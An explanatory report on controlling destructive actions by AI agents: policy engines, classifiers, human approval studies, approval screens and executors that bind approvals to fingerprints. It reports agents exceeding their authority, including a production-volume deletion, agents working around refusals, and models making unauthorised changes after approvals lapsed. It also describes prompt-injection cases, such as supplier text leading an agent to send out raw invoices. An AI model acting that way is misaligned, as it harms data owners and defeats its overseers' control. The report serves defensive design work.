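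Another published test provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models themselves provided almost all of the protection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Yan cites AmPermBench, a stress test from outside Anthropic in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority on deliberately ambiguous prompts.

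Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise customers had not yet switched, and their administrators would get an email first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

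The two positions are compatible if the model can only make a decision stricter. Suppose rule 3 would allow a deletion, but the engineer had told the agent "just list what's unused". A model that reads the conversation could change "allow" to "ask", but it could not change "deny" to "allow", so its mistakes would at worst leave the rules' decision in place or send the approver an extra request. This fits AWS's guidance and uses the model to interpret the conversation, which the rules can't do. On current figures, a model's judgement is too unreliable to be the only check on a permanent deletion.

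### Policies written for a single task

Sapien, a research system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses a model to write the rules. In the design of Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a model reads the user's prompt and the documentation of the available tools before the agent starts work. It then writes a policy for that one task. It normally sees nothing else, so a malicious web page or email can't influence what it writes. (If the user hands over part of the job to a document, such as a to-do list, Sapien writes the rules for that part after the agent has fetched it.)

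The policy specifies which sequences of tool calls the agent may make and can refer to the results of earlier calls. For a prompt such as "delete the staging volumes nobody has used for 30 days", it could require the agent to list the volumes first, then let it delete only the listed volumes that have a staging label and no recent activity. A list of permitted tools could only allow or forbid the delete tool for the whole task.

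Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent and checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office-style tasks. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, it ruled out 62–85%, compared with 22–35% for a list of permitted tools. Auto mode's figures aren't comparable with these because they count dangerous actions that a classifier missed.

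When Sapien blocks a call, it returns the failed condition to the agent and lets the agent try again. It never prompts the user. On the full Toolathlon set, the agent got past 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 blocked calls were followed by an allowed one, and the agent failed 11 of the 20 tasks in which a call was blocked. Most of those blocks were on actions that changed something and had no substitute, such as updating a scheduled payment.

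Deletions are more like those payments. An agent that can't read one file may find the same information elsewhere, but if the task is to delete vol-05, no other action completes it. Returning the refusal to the agent works when the request contains an error the agent can correct, such as a wrong identifier. If the request is correct but risky, the agent has nothing to fix, and a person has to decide. Auto mode combines the two approaches by sending refusals to the agent first and asking the user only after repeated blocks.

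A vague prompt such as "Tidy up staging" could produce a policy that permits far more deletions than the engineer intended, and if the engineer names the wrong volume, Sapien has no basis for blocking the deletion. Tiffany and colleagues leave such cases to a separate confirmation policy that runs after Sapien. The four rules above could serve as that policy. Sapien would limit what the agent could request, and the rules would determine which of the remaining requests needed a human.

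### When users write the rules

If neither a vendor nor a model should set the policy, the obvious alternative is the user. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They all supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, including permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond those tasks.

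The participants fell into three groups. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, 44 people saw only the actions a model had flagged before the study. The model had flagged all seven excessive actions, so this group decided on every one of them. (This was a fixed simulation, unrelated to Anthropic's auto mode.) The remaining 35 people first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

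The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action and 54% in the group with the model. After adjustment, the gap between the rule-writers and the group that reviewed every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule-writers and the group with the model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

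The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". For deletion, 29 of the 35 participants chose "ask". When the agent then proposed to delete the timesheet, 17 of those 29 (59%) agreed, compared with about 36% in each of the other groups. Across all seven excessive actions, the rule-writers let 148 instances through, 133 of which they had personally approved. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the simulation that the agent should never take an action, but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants later approved the action in 24 of those cases.

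Yan can't explain why the rule-writers approved more. The rule-writers saw only the prompts that their own "ask" rules produced, so the groups were answering somewhat different questions. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Decisions in the simulation had no real consequences, and engineers deciding about storage volumes may behave differently.

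The study shows that a rule accomplishes little if it only requires the agent to ask before deleting. The delete category included one deletion the task required and one it didn't. "Never" would have blocked the first and "allow" would have permitted the second, so "ask" was a sensible choice. A policy that distinguishes production from staging, or customer records from test data, can settle many more cases in advance.

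### Standing grants

Approvers who keep seeing the same harmless request will want to approve it permanently. A standing grant lets them do this, but it may also cover requests they never imagined. AWS calls standing grants "persistent trust grants" and points out that they move human judgement from when the action happens to when the grant is made.

AWS recommends tying each grant to a specific command, argument pattern or resource. High-risk operations should either be ineligible for grants or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. The team should be able to inspect and revoke every grant. AWS advises against wildcard grants, which approve every future operation of a type whatever its arguments, because they remove human oversight of that type.

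For the cleanup agent, "may delete volumes" would be a wildcard grant. A safer grant would let the agent delete test-data volumes in one named staging project, at most three a day, until the end of the month. The engine should treat grants as allow rules and check them after the deny rules. Rule 1 would then protect vol-02 even if someone carelessly issued the wildcard grant.

Users often grant broad permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% had allowed any command and 43% had allowed interpreters such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing any command. A user who allows all Python commands so that tests can run also allows a Python script that deletes the project. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, because they would otherwise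 let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

A grant should also be an explicit record. Some of the classifier's misses occurred because it treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent for the new one, in effect creating a standing grant that the user had not given. A policy engine can avoid this by applying each approval to only one request, unless the approver has deliberately created a grant with stated limits.

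### When the labels are wrong

The four rules depend on each volume's labels, but they can handle a missing one. If a volume has no environment label, rule 1 doesn't match. Rule 3 doesn't match either, because it requires the label to be staging, so the request goes to a human. If rule 3 instead permitted deleting any volume whose environment was "not production", it could allow an unlabelled production volume to be deleted without human review.

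A wrong label is worse because the engine applies its rules as if the label were correct. Someone might copy a staging configuration to set up a production service and forget to change the label, or load real customer records into a test volume to track down a bug. The agent may well make the same mistake as the engine. Anthropic lists "honest mistakes", such as taking a shared resource for a test one, among the four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

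A model can help apply the labels, but it will get some wrong. Yan built a tool that reads the name and description of each function available to an agent and labels what it can do, such as delete, send or spend. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, 14% of the functions that should have been blocked were not. Sending low-confidence labels to a human reduced this only to 11%, because most of the wrong labels had high confidence. When Yan ran the tool ten times on ten ambiguous functions, the action labels for five of them changed between runs.

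The engine can catch some wrong labels by comparing them with other facts. If a volume is labeled staging but is mounted on a production server, the engine should refer the request to a human. The team must also prevent the agent from editing labels. Otherwise, an agent that was refused permission to delete vol-02 could change the volume's label to staging and try again, which would have much the same effect as editing the policy.

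Even correct labels don't prevent harm that comes from a combination of deletions. Darapaneni and colleagues note that a policy that evaluates one action at a time can't detect a series of permitted actions that are harmful together. Suppose three test volumes hold copies of the same dataset, and the team counts each copy as a tested backup of the others. An agent asks to delete all three. The engine checks each request while all three volumes still exist, so it finds two backups each time. Rule 3 therefore allows all three deletions, and the dataset is lost. The engine could prevent this by not counting backups that are themselves awaiting deletion, but only if someone has anticipated the problem and written that rule.

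## What human approval catches and what it misses

The four rules sent eleven of the twelve volumes to a person for approval. Suppose the approver is the colleague who looks after the team's storage. She stops at vol-07, which has a staging label but no label for what it holds. She remembers that a live mapping service writes its quarterly backups there, because production storage was full when somebody set up the job. A volume that receives one backup a quarter can easily go 30 days without a read or a write. She removes vol-07 from the request and approves the other ten, and the store splits the record as it did for vol-02.

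The agent's evidence and every label the policy engine checked were accurate, but the approver knew about a dependency that nobody had recorded. She might also know what a volume is for, or what is happening this week. If a migration failed overnight, the team may need the old volumes again, and engineers investigating an outage may want a disk left unchanged. A rule can check such facts only after someone records them, so the approver should also label vol-07. Otherwise, catching the next mistaken request to delete it will also depend on her memory.

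For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the C drive (the main disk of a Windows computer), wants to know the reason for any deletion and prefers to separate request from execution by carrying out justified deletions personally.

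### One dangerous command in a coding session

These answers are self-reported, but Anthropic has also tested how people behave. It published the results in August 2026, when it made auto mode, its classifier for agents' tool calls, the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment that existed only for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

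Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that blocked a command whenever either the tester or the classifier rejected it would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught the same share of the classifier's 116 misses as they caught overall, they would have stopped about 16 of them. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too, which weakens the case for relying on human approval to catch what the software misses.

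But the experiment measured attention, and the testers couldn't use the kind of knowledge that saved vol-07. The planted command was obviously dangerous, and the testers had no history with the project it would have damaged. A classifier can recognise such a command from its text and the conversation, but it has no record of where a mapping service keeps its backups. The small gain from adding a person therefore means that people are a poor filter for commands that software can already recognise as dangerous, not that an approver adds nothing to a deletion policy. A policy engine should deny those commands before they reach an approver.

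The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as similar prompts accumulate. Anthropic's post doesn't specify whether the dangerous commands were placed at random points in the sessions. If they weren't, some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start.

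There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the comparison to justify turning it on for most customers. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing of their own to lose. Each of them saw only one planted command, which is enough to estimate an average but gives little indication of how any one person would do over a month of real requests. Developers guarding their own data would probably do better, but even if they caught three times as many of these commands, they would still approve about 59% of them.

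Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, accepts that a classifier works better than constant confirmation prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation before accepting Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. In response, he looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Keeping the deletion credential in a separate executor serves the same purpose.

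Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. In 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, with a severity comparable to deleting rows from a production database or worse. These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and users chose their own mode. If the pipeline flags more harmless sessions under auto mode, for example by flagging attempts that the classifier then blocks, the gap would look larger than it is.

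### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The rise from 93% could mean that users pay less attention, that agents propose fewer bad commands, or that the more cautious users have moved to auto mode. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which requests were bad, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

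Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of single prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, and the difference does show that users will say no when something gives them a reason to.

The higher rejection rate for plans can't show that reviewing plans catches more danger. A plan arrives before the work starts, so rejecting it wastes little work and often just means "do it another way". A user may also reject a whole plan because they dislike one step. If a plan has sixteen steps, each with an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, and one objection is enough for rejection, the user will reject about 39% of such plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real plans may not work this way, but the higher rate could arise without users scrutinizing each step more closely.

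Putting the eleven volumes on one screen still has a practical advantage over sending eleven prompts, because the approver can compare them and spot an odd one. She must be able to reject individual deletions, though, because having to accept or reject the whole batch would push her towards accepting a list that is mostly fine.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they would read nothing if they had three hours to deliver something. Users may check deletions more carefully than most requests, since 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But people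 tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about consent prompts before running their own study. Three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, because a user who asks for a standing permission may only want fewer prompts.

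The closest evidence about people working through a real queue comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

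Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who sees nothing wrong has little to comment on. Approvals and comments would therefore move in opposite directions even if everybody read as closely as before. The agents also received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. They say they can't establish the cause. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean slower reading but more likely means a longer backlog.

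How often bad requests occur probably matters as much as how many requests there are. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, players approved obviously destructive commands, such as erasing an entire disk, only 11.7% of the time. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of theirs. The two groups saw different commands in different settings, so nobody can attribute the gap to one cause. But the players knew to look for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Anthropic's testers had no such warning and met one dangerous command among many safe ones, which is much closer to an approver's ordinary work.

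The players' caution also led them to block safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear a project's build output, a routine deletion of files that the next build recreates. Refusing every deletion would prevent data loss but also keep the agent from finishing its job. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### Four ways to present the same request

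A careful approver can still accept a bad request if the screen leaves out what makes it bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is permitted and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

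They tested four interfaces on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. The first gave a short description of the proposed action. The second added the action's exact arguments, and the third added the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around a sentence stating the combined effect of the proposed action and the steps before it. In the auditor example, that sentence stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's rule.

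Each volunteer decided on twelve requests, six of them harmless and six that violated the user's instruction, which makes 960 decisions in total.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 91.7% (110 of 120) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% (52 of 120) | 90.0% (108 of 120) | 23.4 seconds |
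| Instruction and chronological log | 32.5% (39 of 120) | 87.5% (105 of 120) | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts arranged by consequence | 24.2% (29 of 120) | 85.8% (103 of 120) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the information was arranged by consequence. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the second drop was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. (Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true difference has a 95% chance of lying in that range.) The new arrangement probably helped, but the study is too small to rule out that it had no effect. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved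 7 of 30 with either the log or the new arrangement.

Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests when half of the requests they saw were unsafe. At those rates, an approver who saw 1,000 deletion requests, 20 of them bad, would stop about 15 of the bad ones and refuse about 139 good ones. With the short description, she would stop 9 bad ones and refuse about 82 good ones. The better screen is an easy choice for deletions, because a mistaken refusal can be reversed the next day and a mistaken approval may not be reversible. But the rates probably wouldn't hold. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and an approver who has refused 139 good requests may start to refuse less.

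The volunteers came from social media and weren't professional reviewers. Their scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Neither this study nor Anthropic's tested professional approvers working through a queue of deletions. They might do better because they know the systems, or worse because almost every request in their queue is fine.

### What a deletion screen should contain

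Current products mostly use something close to the barest of these four interfaces. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), most approval prompts in production consist of a raw command on a single line.

A command's text doesn't always show what the command will do. The command that Wauters's players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has saved as "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, included the script's full text, but 64.7% of players still approved the command. Outside the game, 31 of the 290 reports of file damage collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also involved prompts that showed the command instead of its effect on the files.

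An approval request that reads only "delete vol-07" gives the approver almost no information. Hossain and colleagues' design principles suggest that the request should restate the user's instruction word for word, identify the exact action, state its combined consequence and link every claim to its evidence. Applied to deletions, these principles give six items.

| Item | Entry for vol-07 | Source |
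| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact target | vol-07, 400 GB, staging label, no label for contents | Storage service |
| Dependants | None on record (the inventory covers staging only) | Service inventory |
| Last use | One large write 41 days ago, another 92 days before that | Storage metrics |
| Backup status | No copy outside the volume | Backup system |
| Original instruction | "Tidy up the staging storage nobody is using" | The engineer's own message |
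| Reason | "Remove unused storage from staging" | The agent, unverified |

Two large writes about three months apart look like a quarterly job. The approver in the example happened to remember the mapping service, but a colleague who had never heard of it could see the pattern and ask someone. If the field had contained only "idle for 30 days", it would have been accurate, but the colleague would not have seen the pattern.

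The dependants entry reads "none on record" because the inventory can't establish that there are none. Hossain and colleagues want screens to show where evidence is missing. Without this, someone approving a deletion could mistake a volume that nobody has checked for one that nothing uses.

An approver who knows the backup status can judge how serious a mistaken deletion would be. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it, because their participants considered both the type of action and whether they could undo it. For the three test volumes that counted as each other's backups, the screen should show that deleting all three will leave no copy.

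Like the policy engine, the screen must take the first four items from the systems that manage the data, and it should label the agent's reason as the agent's claim. Hossain and colleagues' interface relies on a recorder that captures the calls an agent made and does not use the agent's description of them. If the PocketOS agent had filed a request that called its target a staging volume, an approver who trusted that description could have approved the deletion. The storage service's records would have shown that the volume belonged to production and that deleting it would also delete its backups.

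She should also see the original instruction next to the reason, because a request can be technically sound and still exceed what the engineer wanted. Salerno and colleagues interviewed several people whose agents stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. If the engineer had written "list the staging storage nobody is using", the approver would see at a glance that a deletion request didn't match, even if she knew nothing about the volumes.

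Giving approvers more information may not help. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount to read. The approval screen should link to the full log instead of displaying it. One sentence directly above the buttons can state the combined effect, for instance that approval will permanently erase eleven volumes and that one of them, vol-07, has no copy anywhere else.

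A summary of an action's consequences is persuasive, so it needs to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues call this summary a new point of trust, and they haven't tested whether reviewers would notice a false one. They did test the software that would generate the summaries. On 80 scripted cases in which the violation depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 violations with complete records of the agent's activity and 51 with partial records. A deletion screen built on an incomplete inventory would have the same weakness, and an approver who reads "no dependants" every day will stop questioning how the system determined that.

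The approver's answer should also specify how far a refusal extends. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or had worked around the refusal. An agent without the credential to delete can't work around a refusal that way, but it can file the same request again with a different reason. The approver should be able to refuse the deletion of vol-07 for now, refuse it permanently, or tell the agent to stop proposing deletions for this task. The policy engine could then deny repeat requests without asking her again.

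### Who should approve

The engineer who started the cleanup knows what "tidy up" was supposed to mean and can answer quickly, but also wants the task finished and may share the agent's mistake, such as believing that everything in staging is disposable. In Yan's simulation, about a third of the people who reviewed every action approved the unrequested deletion of the old timesheet. Participants felt about equally in control under each permission system, although some systems protected them better than others. An approver's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the approval works.

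A colleague outside the task has no deadline to meet and may know about other people's data, as the storage colleague did with vol-07. But someone who knows nothing about the task has to rely on what the screen shows, and may approve on the assumption that the engineer had a reason.

Ownership of the data seems the best basis for choosing who approves a deletion. If only the engineer uses a volume, the engineer's approval is enough. If other people or services may depend on it, whoever is responsible for the volume should decide, with the engineer's instruction shown on the approval screen. If nobody knows who is responsible, that is a reason to keep the data until somebody finds out. These recommendations are inferred from what each person is likely to know, because none of these studies compares approval by the person who set the task with approval by someone independent.

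Requiring two approvers adds limited protection. If two of Anthropic's testers had reviewed each command and erred independently, at least one would have blocked it about 25% of the time (1 − 0.864²). Real reviewers looking at the same screen would probably miss many of the same things, and each may check less carefully because the other is there. A second approver is more useful if they know things the first doesn't. For the staging volumes, the engineer could confirm what they are for, and the storage colleague could check whether anything depends on them.

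Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too many of an agent's requests, and auditing anyone with a long unbroken run of approvals. Auditing is easy to apply to deletions, but rotation is harder because it sends some requests to people who have never heard of the mapping service. At least for a small team, it may work better to keep a fixed approver for each group of volumes and have the policy engine send approvers fewer requests.

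A team can test its own approvers without waiting for better studies. It can borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a request that an attentive person should refuse, such as one to delete an empty, disposable volume that is labeled on the approval screen as the only copy of data in use. If the approver says yes, the team loses no data and learns that a harmful request could get through. Approvers should know that these tests happen, but not when, and knowing may make them read more closely.

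## Carrying out exactly what was approved

Alice, the storage colleague, has removed vol-07 from the request and approved the other ten volumes. A few hours later, the executor is ready to delete them. If the only record of her decision is a log line that reads "Alice approved", the executor can't determine whether she approved ten volumes or eleven, what state they were in when she looked, or which version of the policy sent her the request. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same log line to argue that a log describes past events and can't authorise the next action. The executor needs a record that it can compare with the action it is about to take.

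Shipped products have run actions that users hadn't approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product ran something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. Cursor, for example, displayed a command but ran it with hidden arguments. In the other five, something had changed after the approval. In OpenClaw, for example, a user's approval to run a script still worked after somebody rewrote the script. The vendors have fixed all 17. Santos-Grueiro selected advisories that showed this problem, so they don't show how common it is.

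### The executor's steps

Like a rule-based policy engine, the executor should be ordinary software with no language model in it. It works through eight steps.

| Step | What the executor does | Result for the ten volumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fetch | Reads the record from the request store, never from the agent | Ten volumes, status "approved" |
| 2. Check authority and expiry | Confirms that Alice may approve these deletions and that her approval is still in force | In force |
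| 3. Compare fingerprints | Checks that the action about to run is the one she approved | Match, for the list without vol-07 |
| 4. Revalidate | Reads the current state of each volume from the storage service | vol-03 now belongs to a running service |
| 5. Claim | Marks the approval as used, so that no other run can use it | Claimed |
| 6. Delete | Sends one call per volume, with a short-lived credential | Nine calls |
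| 7. Verify | Asks the storage service whether the volumes are gone | Nine gone |
| 8. Record | Writes a result for each volume and sets the status | Nine deleted, vol-03 refused, status "failed" |

The record ends as "failed" because one target remains, but the individual results show that nothing went wrong with the other nine.

The second step has to cover withdrawal as well as expiry. Suppose Alice hears that last night's migration failed and takes back her approval. The volumes haven't changed, so an executor that checked only the volumes would still delete them.

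The executor must also check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose Alice approves deleting vol-05 on Monday, and on Tuesday somebody writes new data to it. Alice gives a second approval that day to cover the new data, then withdraws it. If the executor checks separately whether any approval for vol-05 is in force and whether any approval covers the current data, Monday's approval passes the first check and Tuesday's passes the second, even though nobody currently approves deleting the new data. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake evidence pooling.

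For the sixth step, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a token that the system creates for one approved action and gives only to the executor. A bug in the executor could then at worst delete something on the approved list. Not every provider offers such tokens. Railway's ordinary tokens can't be limited to certain operations, so the executor would have to hold a much more powerful one, and only the other steps would limit its use.

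An executor may have to wait before it can verify a deletion. According to AWS's documentation for *DeleteVolume*, the call that deletes one of Amazon's cloud disks, a volume can remain in a "deleting" state for several minutes. An executor that recorded success as soon as the service accepted the call would record a deletion that hadn't finished.

### Binding the approval to the edited list

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that software computes from data. Changing any of the data will almost certainly change the string. When Alice approves, the request store should compute the fingerprint from the list on her screen. If it instead attached her approval to the original request's number, the executor would delete eleven volumes, including the mapping service's only backups.

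Bindschaedler and colleagues handle edited approvals with three fingerprints, of the original request, the edit and the result. The system applies the edit (here, "remove vol-07") to the original list and confirms that this produces the final list. The executor then accepts only the final list. The comparison also stops anyone from deliberately swapping the list after approval.

Two lists can differ in ways that don't matter, such as order, so the software has to put a request into a standard form before computing its fingerprint. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested this on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. With standard forms written for each tool, the share of equivalent pairs that the system failed to match fell from 13.9% to 0.9%, and it never treated two calls with different effects as equivalent.

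The fingerprint can cover more than the list. In the scheme of Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, an approval carries a code τ:

τ = MACₖ(canon(*a*) ‖ canon(π(*z*)) ‖ *n*)

Here *a* is the action and *z* is the system's state at the time of approval. The function π selects the parts of *z* that matter for permission, such as who holds authority and which policy applies, and "canon" puts data into standard form. The number *n* can be used only once, and ‖ joins the pieces. MAC computes a fingerprint using a secret key *k*, so the agent can't produce a valid one itself.

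Shu tested which parts of this are necessary by changing facts between approval and execution. In 4,403 cases, the change meant the action should no longer go ahead. A system that checked only at the time of approval carried out all 4,403 of these actions. Binding the approval to the action alone let 60.5% of them through, and binding it to the state and authority alone let 39.0% through. Binding it to all three let none through. All four versions carried out all 5,899 actions that were still valid.

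Shu's own software generated the changes, and a check will catch changes to the facts it covers. On a test suite by other researchers, Shu's method let invalid actions through in 25% of 2,560 attack scenarios, because some depended on facts it didn't cover. Covering too many facts can block valid actions. An earlier version also compared an internal identifier that another component sometimes regenerated, so it refused valid actions whose permissions hadn't changed.

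### Checking the volumes again

Since Alice's approval, somebody has attached vol-03 to a running service. The approved list hasn't changed, so its fingerprint still matches. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete call while it waits for approval and later resumes from the saved copy, so that no parameter can change in between. This protects well against a changed list, but attaching vol-03 to a service doesn't alter the saved call. Only revalidation, which means checking immediately before execution that the facts behind the approval still hold, can detect the running service.

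The agent is unlikely to check reliably that an approval still holds before acting on it. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks on local services and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. When the models weren't told, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When a notice told them, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Sonnet 5.5 in none. A tool for looking up the current status helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it in 34 runs and made two unauthorised changes. Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12 runs and made 22 unauthorised changes. The models mostly avoided unauthorised changes when they knew the approval or conditions had changed, but some seldom checked.

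Santos-Grueiro found that the approval features of LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building agents, run an approved call without rereading the approval policy or the state of outside systems. The OpenAI Agents SDK looks up the approval decision at execution time and ties it to a fingerprint of the call's arguments. This would detect a change to the deletion list, but not a volume attached after approval.

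The executor has to decide which changes matter. It could refuse whenever anything has changed, or it could check whether the action is still acceptable under current conditions. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) compares the two approaches in a test that changed the inputs of about a fifth of transactions after the agent had prepared them. The strict version completed 80.1% of all transactions, while the version that rechecked them completed 92.8% and let no invalid change through. The changes were artificial, but the trade-off applies to deletions too. A new write to vol-05, even a small one, should block its deletion, but a new cost label shouldn't. If the executor can't tell whether a change matters, it should refuse, since the only consequence is another request.

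It should also check the action against the current policy again, because the team may have added a rule since Alice's approval, such as a ban on deleting any staging volume this week. One of the 17 advisories describes a failure of this kind, where OpenClaw carried out a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy.

Something can change between the check and the deletion, however late the check runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. AWS guards against it when a volume has been attached to a server since the check, because its delete call works only on unattached volumes. But the call would still delete an unattached volume that somebody wrote to a second ago.

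Santos-Grueiro's general solution is to have the service that makes the change check the authority in the same indivisible operation. If a different service keeps the approvals, that service issues a reservation, which is a single-use permit for one exact change that expires if unused. The service making the change uses up the reservation as it writes. However, withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued. A team that rents its disks usually can't add such a check to the provider's servers, but its executor can keep the gap between check and deletion short by rechecking each volume right before deleting it, rather than only checking the whole list once.

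Rechecking each volume just before deleting it also protects the dataset that the policy engine would have lost by counting the three copies as backups of each other. The executor would find two other copies for the first volume, one for the second and none for the third, so it would refuse to delete the third. It must count a volume in the "deleting" state as gone, or it could still delete all three.

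### Refusing one volume or the whole batch

The executor refused vol-03 and deleted the other nine. It could also have refused all ten, on the grounds that Alice approved a list of ten and it could no longer delete the whole list.

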